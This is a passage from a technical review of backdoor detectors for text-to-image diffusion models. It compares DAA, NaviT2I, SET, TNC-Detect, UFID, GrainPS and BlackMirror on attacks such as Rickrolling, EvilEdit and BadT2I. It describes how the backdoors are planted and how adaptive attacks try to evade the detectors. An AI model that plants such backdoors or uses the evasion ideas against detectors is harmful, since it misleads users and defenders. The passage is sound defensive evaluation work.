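AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. By this measure, DAA-S leads FTT by 7.7 points instead of 38. Most of the lead comes from EvilEdit, where DAA-S scored 23 points higher, and VillanDiffusion, where it scored 11 higher. On Rickrolling, IBA and BadT2I, the two detectors are within four points, and UFID beats both on BadT2I. DAA's signal seems better than FTT's, particularly on EvilEdit, but the F1 scores exaggerate the difference. Refitting FTT's threshold and CDA's classifier on the same training prompts would have shown how much they exaggerate it.

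As a baseline for the F1 scores, a program that flags every prompt scores 66.67% on a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, because it has 100% recall and 50% precision. That is well above the averages of FTT, CDA and UFID, equal to DAA-S's score on IBA, and higher than DAA-S's score on BadT2I. DAA-S almost certainly didn't flag every IBA prompt, though. Given its AUROC of 97.54%, it more likely detected 50% to 53% of the triggered prompts and raised few false alarms. So DAA-S seems to have missed about half of the triggered prompts from new IBA backdoors, even though its threshold was fitted partly on IBA.

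Wang and colleagues added a sixth attack scenario in a December 2025 revision of the paper. The averages are now 79.27% for F1 and 86.27% for AUROC. If the results for the first five stayed the same, the sixth had an F1 of about 78% and an AUROC of about 79%, close to the results for EvilEdit.

### Settings chosen with all five families in view

DAA has few parameters to fit. Wang and colleagues describe its training as a search for the best starting step t, span s and threshold, and they report F1 on the training prompts for 36 combinations of t and s. For DAA-S, 15 other combinations scored within one point of the best result, 83.46%. The choice among these 16 hardly matters, and the combinations that scored almost zero probably failed only because the threshold stayed fixed.

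They made the remaining choices differently, by comparing average results over all five families. For the end marker's γ, they tried six values and kept −10 because it had the best average AUROC. The results they list for −10 are identical to those in the main test, so they appear to have chosen it using the test prompts, as they did with c. The choice made little difference to the average AUROC, which ranged only from 86.7% to 87.7% across the six values.

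The way of comparing two maps made more difference to individual attacks. With SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, in place of the Frobenius norm, DAA-S would have done better on both object-swapping families and worse on the others that matter most to its average:

| Comparison of maps | Rickrolling AUROC | VillanDiffusion AUROC | EvilEdit AUROC | IBA AUROC | BadT2I AUROC | Average AUROC |
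|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 99.80% | 99.49% | 80.19% | 97.54% | 61.26% | 87.67% |
| SSIM | 92.28% | 99.82% | 85.55% | 83.37% | 71.24% | 86.45% |

The two averages are close, so the decision depended on the mix of attacks. Researchers who had only EvilEdit and BadT2I would have picked SSIM, and their detector would have been about 14 points worse on IBA. This kind of choice fits the detector to known attacks, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like training.

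Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about DAA. EvilEdit plants its backdoor by rewriting the weights that turn tokens into keys and values, and the version they modified leaves the end marker out of that calculation. The change lowered DAA-S's AUROC only from 85.95% to 82.83%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 56%. This is encouraging, but the attacker only removes one token from a formula and never optimises the backdoor against DAA's score, so a more determined attacker might do better.

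### Training on one family and testing on the others

Wang and colleagues trained each DAA variant on one attack family at a time and measured its AUROC on all five. The resulting five-by-five matrix is the closest they come to testing DAA on unknown attacks.

| Family used for training | DAA-S, average AUROC over all five families | DAA-S compared with DAA-I |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 90.26% | One of DAA-S's two best results |
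| VillanDiffusion | 90.27% | One of DAA-S's two best results |
| EvilEdit | No figure in the text | Worse than DAA-I |
| IBA | No figure in the text | Worse than DAA-I |
| BadT2I | No figure in the text | Worse than DAA-I |

DAA-I, by contrast, scored about the same on a given attack whichever family supplied the training data, and it did badly on BadT2I every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that DAA-S does very well in some conditions but generalises less reliably than DAA-I.

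The averages of about 90% include the family used for training. If Rickrolling scored 99.8% after training on Rickrolling, as it did in the main test, the other four families would have averaged about 88%. That would still be a good result, and better than the 84.6% the same four averaged in the main test after training on all five families.

It is odd that the detector improves when trained on fewer attacks, and the most likely reason is that training selected a different window of denoising steps. If training meant the same thing here as in the rest of the paper, Wang and colleagues refitted t, s and the threshold for each row of the matrix. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the only fitted settings that could affect the matrix are the starting step and the span, which determine the few denoising steps during which DAA tracks the maps. The search picked these for their F1, and the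 combination with the best F1 need not have the best AUROC. Training on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion may have led to a window that ranks prompts slightly better than the one chosen on all five families. The transfer test may also have used different prompts, since DAA-S's AUROC on the standard EvilEdit attack differs by almost six points between two other experiments in the paper.

On this reading, the matrix mainly shows that a time window chosen for one attack often suits others. This explains why DAA-I's results were so steady. Only its window can change, and different training families could easily lead to the same window or an equally good one. DAA-S is more sensitive, and a poor window chosen on one of the three newer attacks could explain its weaker rows.

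The matrix provides some evidence about how far the signal itself generalises. Wang and colleagues first saw the slow end marker in Rickrolling, but it also separates VillanDiffusion and IBA prompts well, even though those attacks alter other parts of the model or use a very different trigger. Refitting doesn't fix the weaker results on EvilEdit and BadT2I. DAA had training prompts from both families in the main test and still reached only about 80% on EvilEdit and 61% on BadT2I.

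Wang and colleagues report no recall, F1 or false-positive rate for DAA when its threshold is fitted to Rickrolling and applied to another attack family, which is how a defender who had fitted it to Rickrolling would use it. They do report F1 for a detector fitted on one base model and applied to two others, but only against Rickrolling. They also found that EvilEdit and BadT2I prompts have scores much closer to those of clean prompts, so a threshold that separates Rickrolling cleanly could be too low to catch many of them. FTT's threshold from Rickrolling missed 29% of triggered prompts from VillanDiffusion, even though both were among its two original families.

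The other choices also remain untested on a new family. Nothing in the paper suggests that Wang and colleagues chose c, γ or the Frobenius norm again for each row, so results from all five families had already shaped the detector before the transfer test began. A stricter experiment would make every choice using only four families, then count how many triggered prompts the detector catches in the fifth and how many clean prompts it flags.

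## Detectors calibrated on clean prompts alone

Fitting FTT, CDA or DAA takes triggered prompts. Some developers avoid this by setting the threshold from clean prompts alone. NaviT2I and SET both work this way, and Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, describe a third such detector, TNC-Detect. (They are a different group from the one that made T2IShield and DAA.)

The hope is that a detector built like this will cope better with new attacks. Spelled out, the argument is:

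1. The detector learns only what clean prompts look like.
2. It never sees an attack, so it cannot overfit to one.
3. Triggered prompts look different from clean ones, whatever the attack.
4. The detector will therefore catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

The conclusion does not follow without step 3. A detector that measured only prompt length could learn from clean prompts alone and so could not overfit to an attack, but it would miss nearly every trigger because triggers hardly change a prompt's length. Step 1 also fails if developers choose the detector's settings by testing them on attacks, as happened with SET.

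Whether or not the whole argument works, calibrating on clean prompts has a clear advantage because a defender can recalculate the threshold from clean prompts run through the suspect model. This can correct for changes that a backdoor makes to how the model processes clean prompts, which probably happened in FTT's VillanDiffusion test.

### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

Zhai et al. first tested models backdoored by Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit. They replaced one token of a prompt with padding and measured how much this changed the share of the model's neurons whose output exceeded a threshold. Replacing a trigger changed this share more than replacing an ordinary word in a clean prompt, and the difference was clearest in the first denoising steps.

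NaviT2I uses a finer version of this measurement:

1. Take a prompt c and mask each token in turn, skipping very common words such as "a" and "with". This gives one masked prompt c_k for each remaining token.
2. Run a single denoising step on c and on each c_k, from the same starting noise. For most layers, the change in activity is δ⁽ˡ⁾(c, c_k) = ‖A⁽ˡ⁾(c) − A⁽ˡ⁾(c_k)‖₁ / n_l, where A⁽ˡ⁾ holds the layer's outputs, n_l is how many there are, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. (In convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the image.) Adding up the layers gives δ(c, c_k).
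3. Divide by the change in meaning: V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖₂, where T is the text encoder's output. Removing an important word should change a lot of neurons, so a large δ is suspicious only if the encoding changed little.
4. Compute the score S(c) = max(V) / mean(V′), where V′ leaves out every value at or above the 75th percentile.
5. Flag the prompt if S(c) > μ + 1.2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean prompts.

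In the following invented example, clean prompts have a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the threshold is 1.98.

| Prompt | Values of V | Mean of V′ | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.93 | 1.29 | No |
| One trigger token added | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, **3.0** | 0.93 | 3.21 | Yes |
| Trigger spread over four tokens | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, **2.8**, **2.9**, **3.0**, **3.1** | 1.70 | 1.82 | No |

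Each of the four trigger tokens in the last row has about the same value as the single trigger token in the row above, but two of the four stay in V′ and raise the mean. The score therefore works best when the trigger is a small part of the prompt.

Zhai et al. support their choice of the first denoising step with a theorem. It bounds how far the denoiser's prediction can differ between any two prompts c and c′:

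‖ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O((1/α) exp(−1/(2σ_t²))).

Here x_t is the noisy image and σ_t is the amount of noise left in it. *NaviDet* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proves the bound for an ideal denoiser trained on a finite set of images. The denoiser's best estimate of the finished picture is an average of those images, each weighted by how close it is to x_t and how probable it is given the prompt. When little noise remains, the closest image gets nearly all the weight, whatever the prompt.

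The theorem supports measuring early, when prompts have the most influence. It does not establish that a trigger stands out from other words, because it applies equally to any two prompts. It also requires every image to have probability at least α under every prompt. A backdoor that always returns the same picture breaks this condition, because every other image then has probability zero.

### How NaviT2I did in its own test

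Zhai et al. tested eight backdoors, each with 500 clean and 500 triggered captions from MS-COCO.

| Backdoor | NaviT2I, AUROC | NaviT2I, accuracy | Best AUROC among FTT, CDA and UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 99.9% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 99.8% | 91.8% | 80.2% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 97.0% | 91.4% | 62.1% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 89.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
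| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 98.9% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Personalisation, "* car" | 99.8% | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 85.5% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| Average | 96.3% | 89.3% | |

The personalisation result is probably the best evidence here for generalisation. Personalisation is the only attack family in the table that was absent from the experiment in which Zhai et al. first saw the effect, and NaviT2I separated its prompts almost perfectly. However, the main text lists no attacks set aside for choosing the 75th percentile or the multiplier 1.2, so even this family may have influenced those settings.

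NaviT2I also needs little compute. An MS-COCO caption has about six tokens worth masking, so each check takes about seven denoising steps instead of 50. On the same graphics card, each check took 1.24 seconds, compared with 7.4 for FTT.

The threshold is less reliable than the score. If clean scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off 1.2 standard deviations above the mean would flag 11.5% of clean prompts, but the published figures imply quite different rates for different backdoors. With half of the prompts triggered, an accuracy of 98.9% on "mignneko" means that NaviT2I flagged at most 2.2% of clean prompts. On Rickrolling's hidden prompts, the AUROC was also 99.9% but the accuracy was only 91.2%. Together, these two figures imply either about 17% false alarms and hardly any misses, or the reverse. The false alarms seem more likely with such a low threshold.

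Zhai et al. also looked for attacks that would defeat the masking. They tried to train a BadT2I backdoor whose trigger was text in the style of the Bible, which leaves no particular word to mask. The backdoor worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and activated on 16.3% of clean ones, so they did not count it as a successful attack. How well NaviT2I would detect a successful attack of this kind therefore remains untested. They also trained a backdoor with a penalty on the activation changes that NaviT2I measures, and report that NaviT2I remained effective against it.

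### SET: enclosing clean prompts in a sphere

NaviT2I changes the prompt, whereas SET leaves the prompt alone and changes the model's attention. SET multiplies the cross-attention scores S = QKᵀ/√d by a factor λ before the softmax:

R^λ(x) = softmax(λS)V.

With λ = 1 the layer behaves normally. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a larger one concentrates it on the tokens that already had the most. The feature that SET records is the size of the resulting change,

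δ(x) = MSE(R^λ(x), R¹(x)),

where MSE is the mean squared difference. SET takes one such number for every combination of five values of λ, five denoising steps and a selection of layers in which the image is 16 by 16 regions. It rescales self-attention too, through which regions of the image influence one another, but records changes only in cross-attention.

Li and colleagues standardise these numbers using clean prompts and pass them through a small neural network g, which gives each prompt a position in a space with fewer dimensions. They average the positions of the clean prompts, drop the few furthest from that average, and average the rest to get a centre c. Training then adjusts the network and a radius R to minimise

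R² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖g(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²),

where N is the number of clean prompts and ν sets roughly what share of them may lie outside the sphere. The first term shrinks the sphere, and the second penalises clean prompts left outside. SET flags a new prompt that falls outside.

No term in this formula pushes triggered prompts away from the centre c. If the network learns to place every prompt close to c, the formula gives a very good value but the detector is useless. SET therefore relies on triggered prompts producing attention changes that the network places far from c, although it was not trained to do so.

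### SET and NaviT2I on the same attacks

Li and colleagues compared the detectors on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit and IBA, using MS-COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SET | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| DAA-S | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | 85.0% | 77.6% |

SET is well ahead, but calibrating on clean prompts doesn't fully explain its lead. NaviT2I is also calibrated on clean prompts, and it scored slightly below DAA-S, which was fitted using triggered prompts. About three quarters of SET's AUROC lead over NaviT2I comes from the IBA attack, and nearly all of the rest from the EvilEdit attack. On the other three attacks, the two detectors are within half a point of each other.

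SET's AUROC of 83.4% on EvilEdit may be too high, because a detector could do fairly well on this test just by identifying prompts about cats. Li and colleagues used 500 random captions as the clean prompts and made the triggered prompts from 500 captions about cats, changing "cat" to "beautiful cat". Zhai et al. avoided this problem by drawing both groups from captions about cats, and the two groups in DAA's evaluation also had matching subjects.

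Its accuracy on EvilEdit was only 65.1%. If clean and triggered scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83.4% would correspond to an accuracy of about 75% at the best threshold. Learning the radius from clean prompts seems to have lowered accuracy by about ten points.

### How attack knowledge returns through the settings

For step 1 of the argument to hold, the detector must learn only from clean prompts. Li and colleagues tested which parts of SET mattered by changing one setting at a time and remeasuring the average AUROC.

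| What they changed | Options and average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 95.1% |
| Number of clean training prompts (default 1,000) | 600: 37.8%; 800: 61.8%; 1,200: 44.5%; 1,500: 70.1% |
| Denoising steps (default: the first five) | "1": 14.3%; "3": 42.0%; "7": 68.3%; "9": 30.8% |
| Part of the denoiser (default: down and up blocks) | Down only: 57.9%; up only: 56.0%; middle only: 53.9%; all: 64.7% |
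| Scaling factors (default: below and above 1) | Below 1 only: 34.3%; above 1 only: 77.6% |
| Self-attention scaling (default: on) | Off: 33.8% |
| Where λ enters the formula (default: before the softmax, keeping V) | Before, without V: 37.5%; after, with V: 45.7%; after, without V: 42.6% |

All 18 alternatives did much worse than the default. The best reached 77.6%, ten fell below chance, and the average was 48.5%. Some of these drops make sense. Scaling after the softmax, for example, multiplies the layer's whole output by λ without changing the tokens' relative weights. It is much harder to explain why a detector that works with 1,000 clean prompts fails with 1,200.

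Li and colleagues suggest that extra prompts bring more variety and enlarge the clean region. A larger radius could explain a drop in accuracy but not in AUROC, which does not use the radius. For AUROC to fall from 95.1% to 44.5%, the network must have ranked the prompts differently. Training may produce very different solutions from one run to the next, which the training formula would allow. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much of the variation is chance.

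The default row matches the main results exactly, so Li and colleagues evidently compared the settings on the same five attacks as in the main test. They name no separate attacks used only for choosing settings, so SET's high average may partly reflect knowledge of the attacks in its test. A defender with 1,200 clean prompts could not discover that discarding 200 of them would fix the detector, because measuring the improvement requires triggered prompts.

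A single SET configuration works on five quite different attacks, which is less likely to be luck than success on one. But the paper does not test that configuration on any other attack. It also claims better results than other detectors across "model configurations, and adaptive settings", though it reports experiments only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and none with an attacker who knows about SET.

### What SET's theorem assumes

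Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why triggered prompts respond differently, which would support step 3. For one layer and one denoising step, let D̄(λ) be the average size of the change when the attention scores are multiplied by λ. Near λ = 1,

D̄(λ) ≈ Γ(λ − 1)²,

where Γ is the average squared rate at which the layer's output changes with λ. Clean prompts have one value, Γ_clean, and triggered prompts have another, Γ_trig. If the two differ, the theorem says that the two average curves differ for every λ close enough to 1, apart from λ = 1 itself.

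The proof is sound, but it starts from the condition that Γ_trig differs from Γ_clean. It doesn't show that a backdoor causes this difference, and Li and colleagues state in their appendix that they assume it does. The proof uses no property of backdoors, so it would apply equally well to prompts about cats and prompts about dogs.

Their own simplified case, with one region and two tokens, can be used to show how the assumption might fail. Suppose the tokens have attention scores a and b and values v₁ and v₂, and that the softmax gives them shares p₁ and p₂. The output then changes with λ at the rate

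p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂).

The table works this out for two invented prompts, with v₁ − v₂ set to 1.

| Gap between scores, a − b | Share of the first token | Rate of change at λ = 1 | Change in output at λ = 0.2 | Change in output at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 76% | 0.21 | −0.20 | +0.24 |
| 2.00 | 88% | 0.21 | −0.28 | +0.12 |

A backdoor that raised the first token's share from 76% to 88% would leave the rate unchanged, so the theorem would not apply. The changes at λ = 0.2 and λ = 7 do differ, and in opposite directions, which may explain why SET does better with factors on both sides of 1. But the theorem covers only factors close to 1, and Li and colleagues accept that its formula may not be accurate at the strengths SET uses.

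The theorem is also about averages, and two groups of prompts with different averages can still overlap so much that no threshold separates them. Nor does it determine which group responds more strongly, whereas SET assumes that triggered prompts end up further from the centre. Under one choice of denoising steps, triggered prompts were usually closer to the centre than clean ones, which gave the AUROC of 14.3% in the table of settings. Reversing the score would have separated the two groups fairly well, but a defender with only clean prompts would have no reason to reverse it.

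### Backdoor Sentinel: sudden changes in the predicted noise

TNC-Detect, the detector in *Backdoor Sentinel*, uses the noise that the denoiser predicts at each step. Wang and colleagues found that these predictions change smoothly from step to step for clean prompts, whereas a trigger causes a jump at certain steps. They measure the difference between neighbouring steps,

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c)),

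where ε̂_t is the predicted noise, and flag a prompt if this exceeds μ_t + k_tσ_t at any step in the first 60% of generation. The mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t come from 500 clean prompts that do not appear in the test. The multiplier k_t varies from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. A constant multiplier of 3 would cause too many false alarms, because each prompt gets about 30 checks. If the checks were independent and followed bell curves, about 4% of clean prompts would fail at least one.

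An auditor could run this test without the model's weights, provided that the company running the model shared its noise predictions. Wang and colleagues tested it on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Backdoor | TNC-Detect, AUROC | TNC-Detect, accuracy | NaviT2I, AUROC | NaviT2I, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 96.7% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 95.8% | 91.2% | 85.8% | 74.5% |
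| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 80.4% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 63.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100.0% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Personalisation, "<dog-toy>" | 81.3% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 52.7% |
| Average | 90.8% | 86.1% | 84.4% | 75.1% |

NaviT2I's accuracy on this version of the personalisation attack is close to guessing, although it scored 95.6% on a different version in its own test. Wang and colleagues explain that this version barely disturbs the early denoising steps and has more effect in the middle or later ones, while NaviT2I measures only the first. This is a good example of step 3 failing. NaviT2I's threshold was set without this attack, so it could not have overfitted to it, but the attack left little trace in what NaviT2I measures.

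TNC-Detect may have a similar gap, because none of the five backdoors it was tested on alters the text encoder, as Rickrolling and IBA do. A tampered encoder can give an untouched denoiser an encoding very close to that of an ordinary prompt, and the denoiser might then predict noise quite smoothly. Other detectors do find signs of Rickrolling inside the denoiser, so TNC-Detect may still catch such attacks, but the published results don't settle the question. In the EvilEdit and personalisation tests, the triggered prompts also mention dogs while the clean ones don't, which is the same problem SET has with cats.

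As with SET, the settings may have been chosen using the test attacks. Wang and colleagues compared constant multipliers with their varying one on the same five attacks, and they name no separate attacks for choosing the range from 2.5 to 6 or the part of generation to check. On BadT2I's invisible-character trigger, accuracy stayed between 93.1% and 96.5% when they varied the number of denoising steps from 20 to 500, and between 93.4% and 94.5% across three sources of clean prompts. These results are much steadier than SET's, but they cover only one backdoor.

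They also tried two attacks aimed at the detector. In one, they trained the backdoor with a penalty on differences between neighbouring noise predictions. Detection got worse as they increased the penalty, but so did the images, with or without the trigger. In the other, they tried to confine the BadT2I backdoor to the last 40% of generation, which TNC-Detect doesn't check. The backdoor never worked there, presumably because the picture's layout was already fixed.

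Tests on other base models had mixed results. Over the four backdoors other than VillanDiffusion, TNC-Detect's average AUROC was 85.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 82.5% on the larger SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, it averaged 87.6% on the two BadT2I backdoors, compared with 50.5% for NaviT2I. But Wang and colleagues had to replace the noise differences with differences between successive noisy images to make TNC-Detect work on Stable Diffusion 3, so that result is for a modified detector.

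An ordinary user can make the calibration inaccurate by changing the guidance strength, the factor s that exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. Image generators usually let users choose this setting. Wang and colleagues calibrated TNC-Detect at a strength of 7.5 and then generated images at other strengths. The backdoor worked every time, but detection became much worse because guidance changes the size of the predicted noise. Recalibrating with clean prompts at the matching strength restored detection. This requires no triggered prompts, but the defender needs a separate set of clean statistics for every guidance strength that users can choose.

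## Attacks whose images still fit the prompt

FTT, DAA, NaviT2I, SET and TNC-Detect all need measurements from inside the generation process. A platform that receives only finished images has to judge by what they show, and how well this works depends on how much of the user's request the backdoor leaves unchanged. The table sorts backdoors this way, using the example of a user who asks for a dog asleep on a bed.

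| Backdoor | What the image shows | Evidence left in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image or hidden prompt (VillanDiffusion, Rickrolling) | The attacker's picture, with no dog and no bed | The image doesn't match the prompt, and different prompts give nearly the same image |
| Replaced object (EvilEdit, personalisation attacks, BadT2I) | A cat asleep on a bed | A requested object is missing and another has taken its place |
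| Added patch or style (BadT2I, Rickrolling's milder version) | A dog asleep on a bed, with a patch in the corner or in black and white | Nothing is missing, but the same addition keeps appearing |
| Planted bias | A dog asleep on a bed, and nearly always a poodle | Nothing is missing or out of place, but an ordinary detail appears too often |

A planted bias is the clearest example of a prompt-aligned attack, in which the images show everything the prompt asked for and change only details it didn't specify.

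### Comparing whole images

UFID relies on the idea that a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, so changing the other words should hardly change the picture. It makes several copies of the prompt and appends a random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It then generates an image from every copy, turns each image into a vector f(y) with a pretrained encoder, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

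D = (2 / (n(n−1))) Σ_{i<j} cos(f(yᵢ), f(yⱼ)),

where n is the number of images. (The published formula leaves out the 2, which halves every score and changes no ranking.) A high D is suspicious, and the threshold comes from clean prompts.

*UFID* supports this with a theorem about models that start from noise and take no prompt. Adding a little extra noise to the input divides the spread of the output by ρ², for clean and triggered inputs alike, so the gap between the clean spread σ_c and the triggered spread σ_b becomes (σ_c − σ_b)/ρ². The theorem concludes that this gap is at least 1, but that is equivalent to its assumption that σ_c is at least σ_b + ρ². It therefore assumes that backdoored images vary less than clean ones. The paper acknowledges this in a remark and accepts that UFID will do worse on backdoors like BadT2I, whose images are as varied as clean ones.

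Li and colleagues, who built BlackMirror, tested an even simpler method as a baseline. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space where an image lies near a text that describes it. The baseline flags a prompt if the cosine similarity between the prompt and its image is low. It needs only one image and no variations.

They also measured the average similarities that UFID and the CLIP baseline rely on:

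| Backdoor | Between images: clean | Between images: triggered | Prompt and image: clean | Prompt and image: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.292 | 0.198 |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.318 | 0.251 |
| Personalisation, dog to cat | not given | not given | 0.316 | 0.213 |
| EvilEdit, dog to cat | not given | not given | 0.317 | 0.277 |
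| BadT2I, dog to cat | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.321 | 0.305 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.321 | 0.320 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.319 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.320 | 0.292 |

When the backdoor controls the whole picture, the similarity between images rises by about 0.13. For the BadT2I backdoors and Rickrolling's black-and-white style, it rises by less than 0.02. With these backdoors, the appended phrase still changes the image as it normally would. For example, if the trigger only turns the dog into a cat, adding "Iron Man" to the prompt puts Iron Man next to the cat.

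The CLIP baseline has a related weakness because it represents the whole prompt as one vector and the whole image as another. An image of a cat on a bed near a window still matches most of a prompt for a dog on a bed near a window. A patch added to the image doesn't conflict with the prompt and lowers the similarity by only 0.0003.

The personalisation attack doesn't fit this pattern. It is supposed to swap one object, but it lowers the prompt-image similarity more than VillanDiffusion does, probably because its trigger word removes more of the scene than the attacker needs. The black-and-white backdoors also differ from each other. Rickrolling's lowers the similarity by 0.028 and BadT2I's by 0.002. The type of target therefore only roughly predicts how much of the prompt the image still matches.

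The table also shows why UFID needs a new threshold for every model. Clean images from the VillanDiffusion model are more alike (0.817) than triggered images from any of the BadT2I models (at most 0.767). A threshold that suits BadT2I would flag most clean prompts on the VillanDiffusion model.

### GrainPS: checking what a word does to its neighbours

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, criticise both UFID and T2IShield for assuming that one trigger is tied to one particular image. This is roughly true under Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, where the attention maps of all the words become alike. Under EvilEdit and personalisation attacks, the other words still shape the image, so the maps look much as they do for a clean prompt.

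Their detector, GrainPS, assumes only that a trigger changes the meaning of at least one object word. It needs white-box access, but it works from the text and the model's weights and never has to generate an image. It has five steps:

1. Label the parts of speech in the prompt and pick out the object words, such as "cat".
2. Pair every word with every object word, which gives combinations such as "beautiful cat".
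3. Encode the combination and the object word separately, and multiply each encoding by the matrices that produce keys and values in the cross-attention layers. The cosine similarity between the two results, averaged over the layers, shows how far the extra word has moved the object word.
4. Subtract the similarity that BERT, an ordinary language model, gives to the same combination and object word. The difference is the semantics alignment score.
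5. Count the combinations in which a word's score falls below −0.29, counting double when the two words are adjacent in the prompt. Flag the prompt if any word's count is too high. (The paper requires the count to exceed 2, but a trigger that affects only the word beside it can't get above 2, so the rule in use is presumably "2 or more".)

The score subtracts BERT's similarity from the cross-attention similarity because many innocent words change an object a great deal. In an invented example, "motorcycle store" and "store" have a cross-attention similarity of 0.60 and a BERT similarity of 0.75, so the score is −0.15 and "motorcycle" passes. "Beautiful" should hardly change a cat, so the BERT similarity between "beautiful cat" and "cat" is 0.95. If a backdoor has turned "beautiful cat" into a zebra and the cross-attention similarity is 0.40, the score is −0.55.

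Xu and colleagues set the cut-off using clean captions alone. They tested six backdoors per attack family on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 300 clean and 300 triggered captions for each backdoor.

| Attack family | GrainPS, F1 | UFID, F1 | T2IShield, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.7% | 74.1% | 87.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.1% | 98.4% | 73.7% |
| Personalisation | 88.4% | 11.1% | 20.4% |
| EvilEdit | 86.9% | 5.9% | 36.0% |

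These results support the criticism. UFID caught only 7% of triggered personalisation prompts and 3% of EvilEdit prompts, although its own paper reports an AUROC above 80% on personalisation attacks. GrainPS also identifies the trigger word during detection, with an F1 of 83.6% on EvilEdit, where T2IShield's search never found it.

But GrainPS also depends on the backdoor changing what an object word means, as all of the families in this test do. A backdoor that adds a patch or a style can leave "dog" meaning dog, and then no combination has to score low. Xu and colleagues didn't test any backdoors like this.

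### BlackMirror: mismatches that persist

Like GrainPS, BlackMirror looks for small mismatches, but it finds them in the generated images and so doesn't need access to the model. The search has two stages.

In the first stage, MirrorMatch, a language model lists the objects that the prompt mentions, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the image. The second list varies from run to run, so BlackMirror makes it five times and keeps the objects that appear in at least three versions. It then sorts the objects into three groups:

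- Safe objects are in both the prompt and the image.
- New objects are in the image but not the prompt.
- Lost objects are in the prompt but not the image.

An object that the model adds or leaves out can be a sign of a backdoor, but most of these mismatches with the prompt are harmless. A model that draws a dog outdoors, for example, will often add a tree that the prompt didn't mention. When Li and colleagues treated every mismatch as a backdoor, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts.

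The second stage, MirrorVerify, filters them. It randomly deletes safe objects from the prompt, generates N = 5 new images, and queries the vision-language model about each suspicious object: "Does the image contain [object]?" The model's preference for "yes" over "no" in image i becomes a probability pᵢ(o). The stability scores are

s_new(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(o) and s_lost(o) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ(o)).

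BlackMirror gives each prompt the highest score of any suspicious object and flags the prompt if that score exceeds 0.999. Suppose a user asks for a dog on a bed near a window, and the image shows a cat on a bed near a window, with a lamp. The probabilities below are invented.

| Suspicious object | Probability of "yes" in the five new images | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (new) | 1.000, 1.000, 0.999, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.9998 |
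| Lamp (new) | 0.98, 0.03, 0.10, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.416 |
| Dog (lost) | 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.998 |

The cat puts the prompt over the threshold. The lamp comes and goes, so it counts as an ordinary addition.

Five values can average more than the 0.999 threshold only if each is above 0.995, so a new object has to be unmistakably present in all five images. If a backdoor works in 80% of images and each image is independent, only about a third of its prompts can pass this test (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

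Patches and styles have their own branches, which use different questions and a plain majority of "yes" over "no" instead of the 0.999 threshold. BlackMirror flags a prompt if any branch does. Each branch covers a type of attack that Li and colleagues already knew about. The object branch can name any object in the image, but the style branch has to choose from oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art, or answer "none". The styles they tested, black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting, are all on that list. A backdoor that imposed another style, such as stained glass, could get the answer "none" every time.

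### How BlackMirror compares with UFID and CLIP

Li and colleagues compared the three black-box methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts a language model wrote in the style of photo captions.

| Backdoor | F1: BlackMirror | F1: UFID | F1: CLIP | False-positive rate: BlackMirror | False-positive rate: UFID | False-positive rate: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 80.00% | 90.91% | 75.76% | 28.12% | 0.00% | 64.00% |
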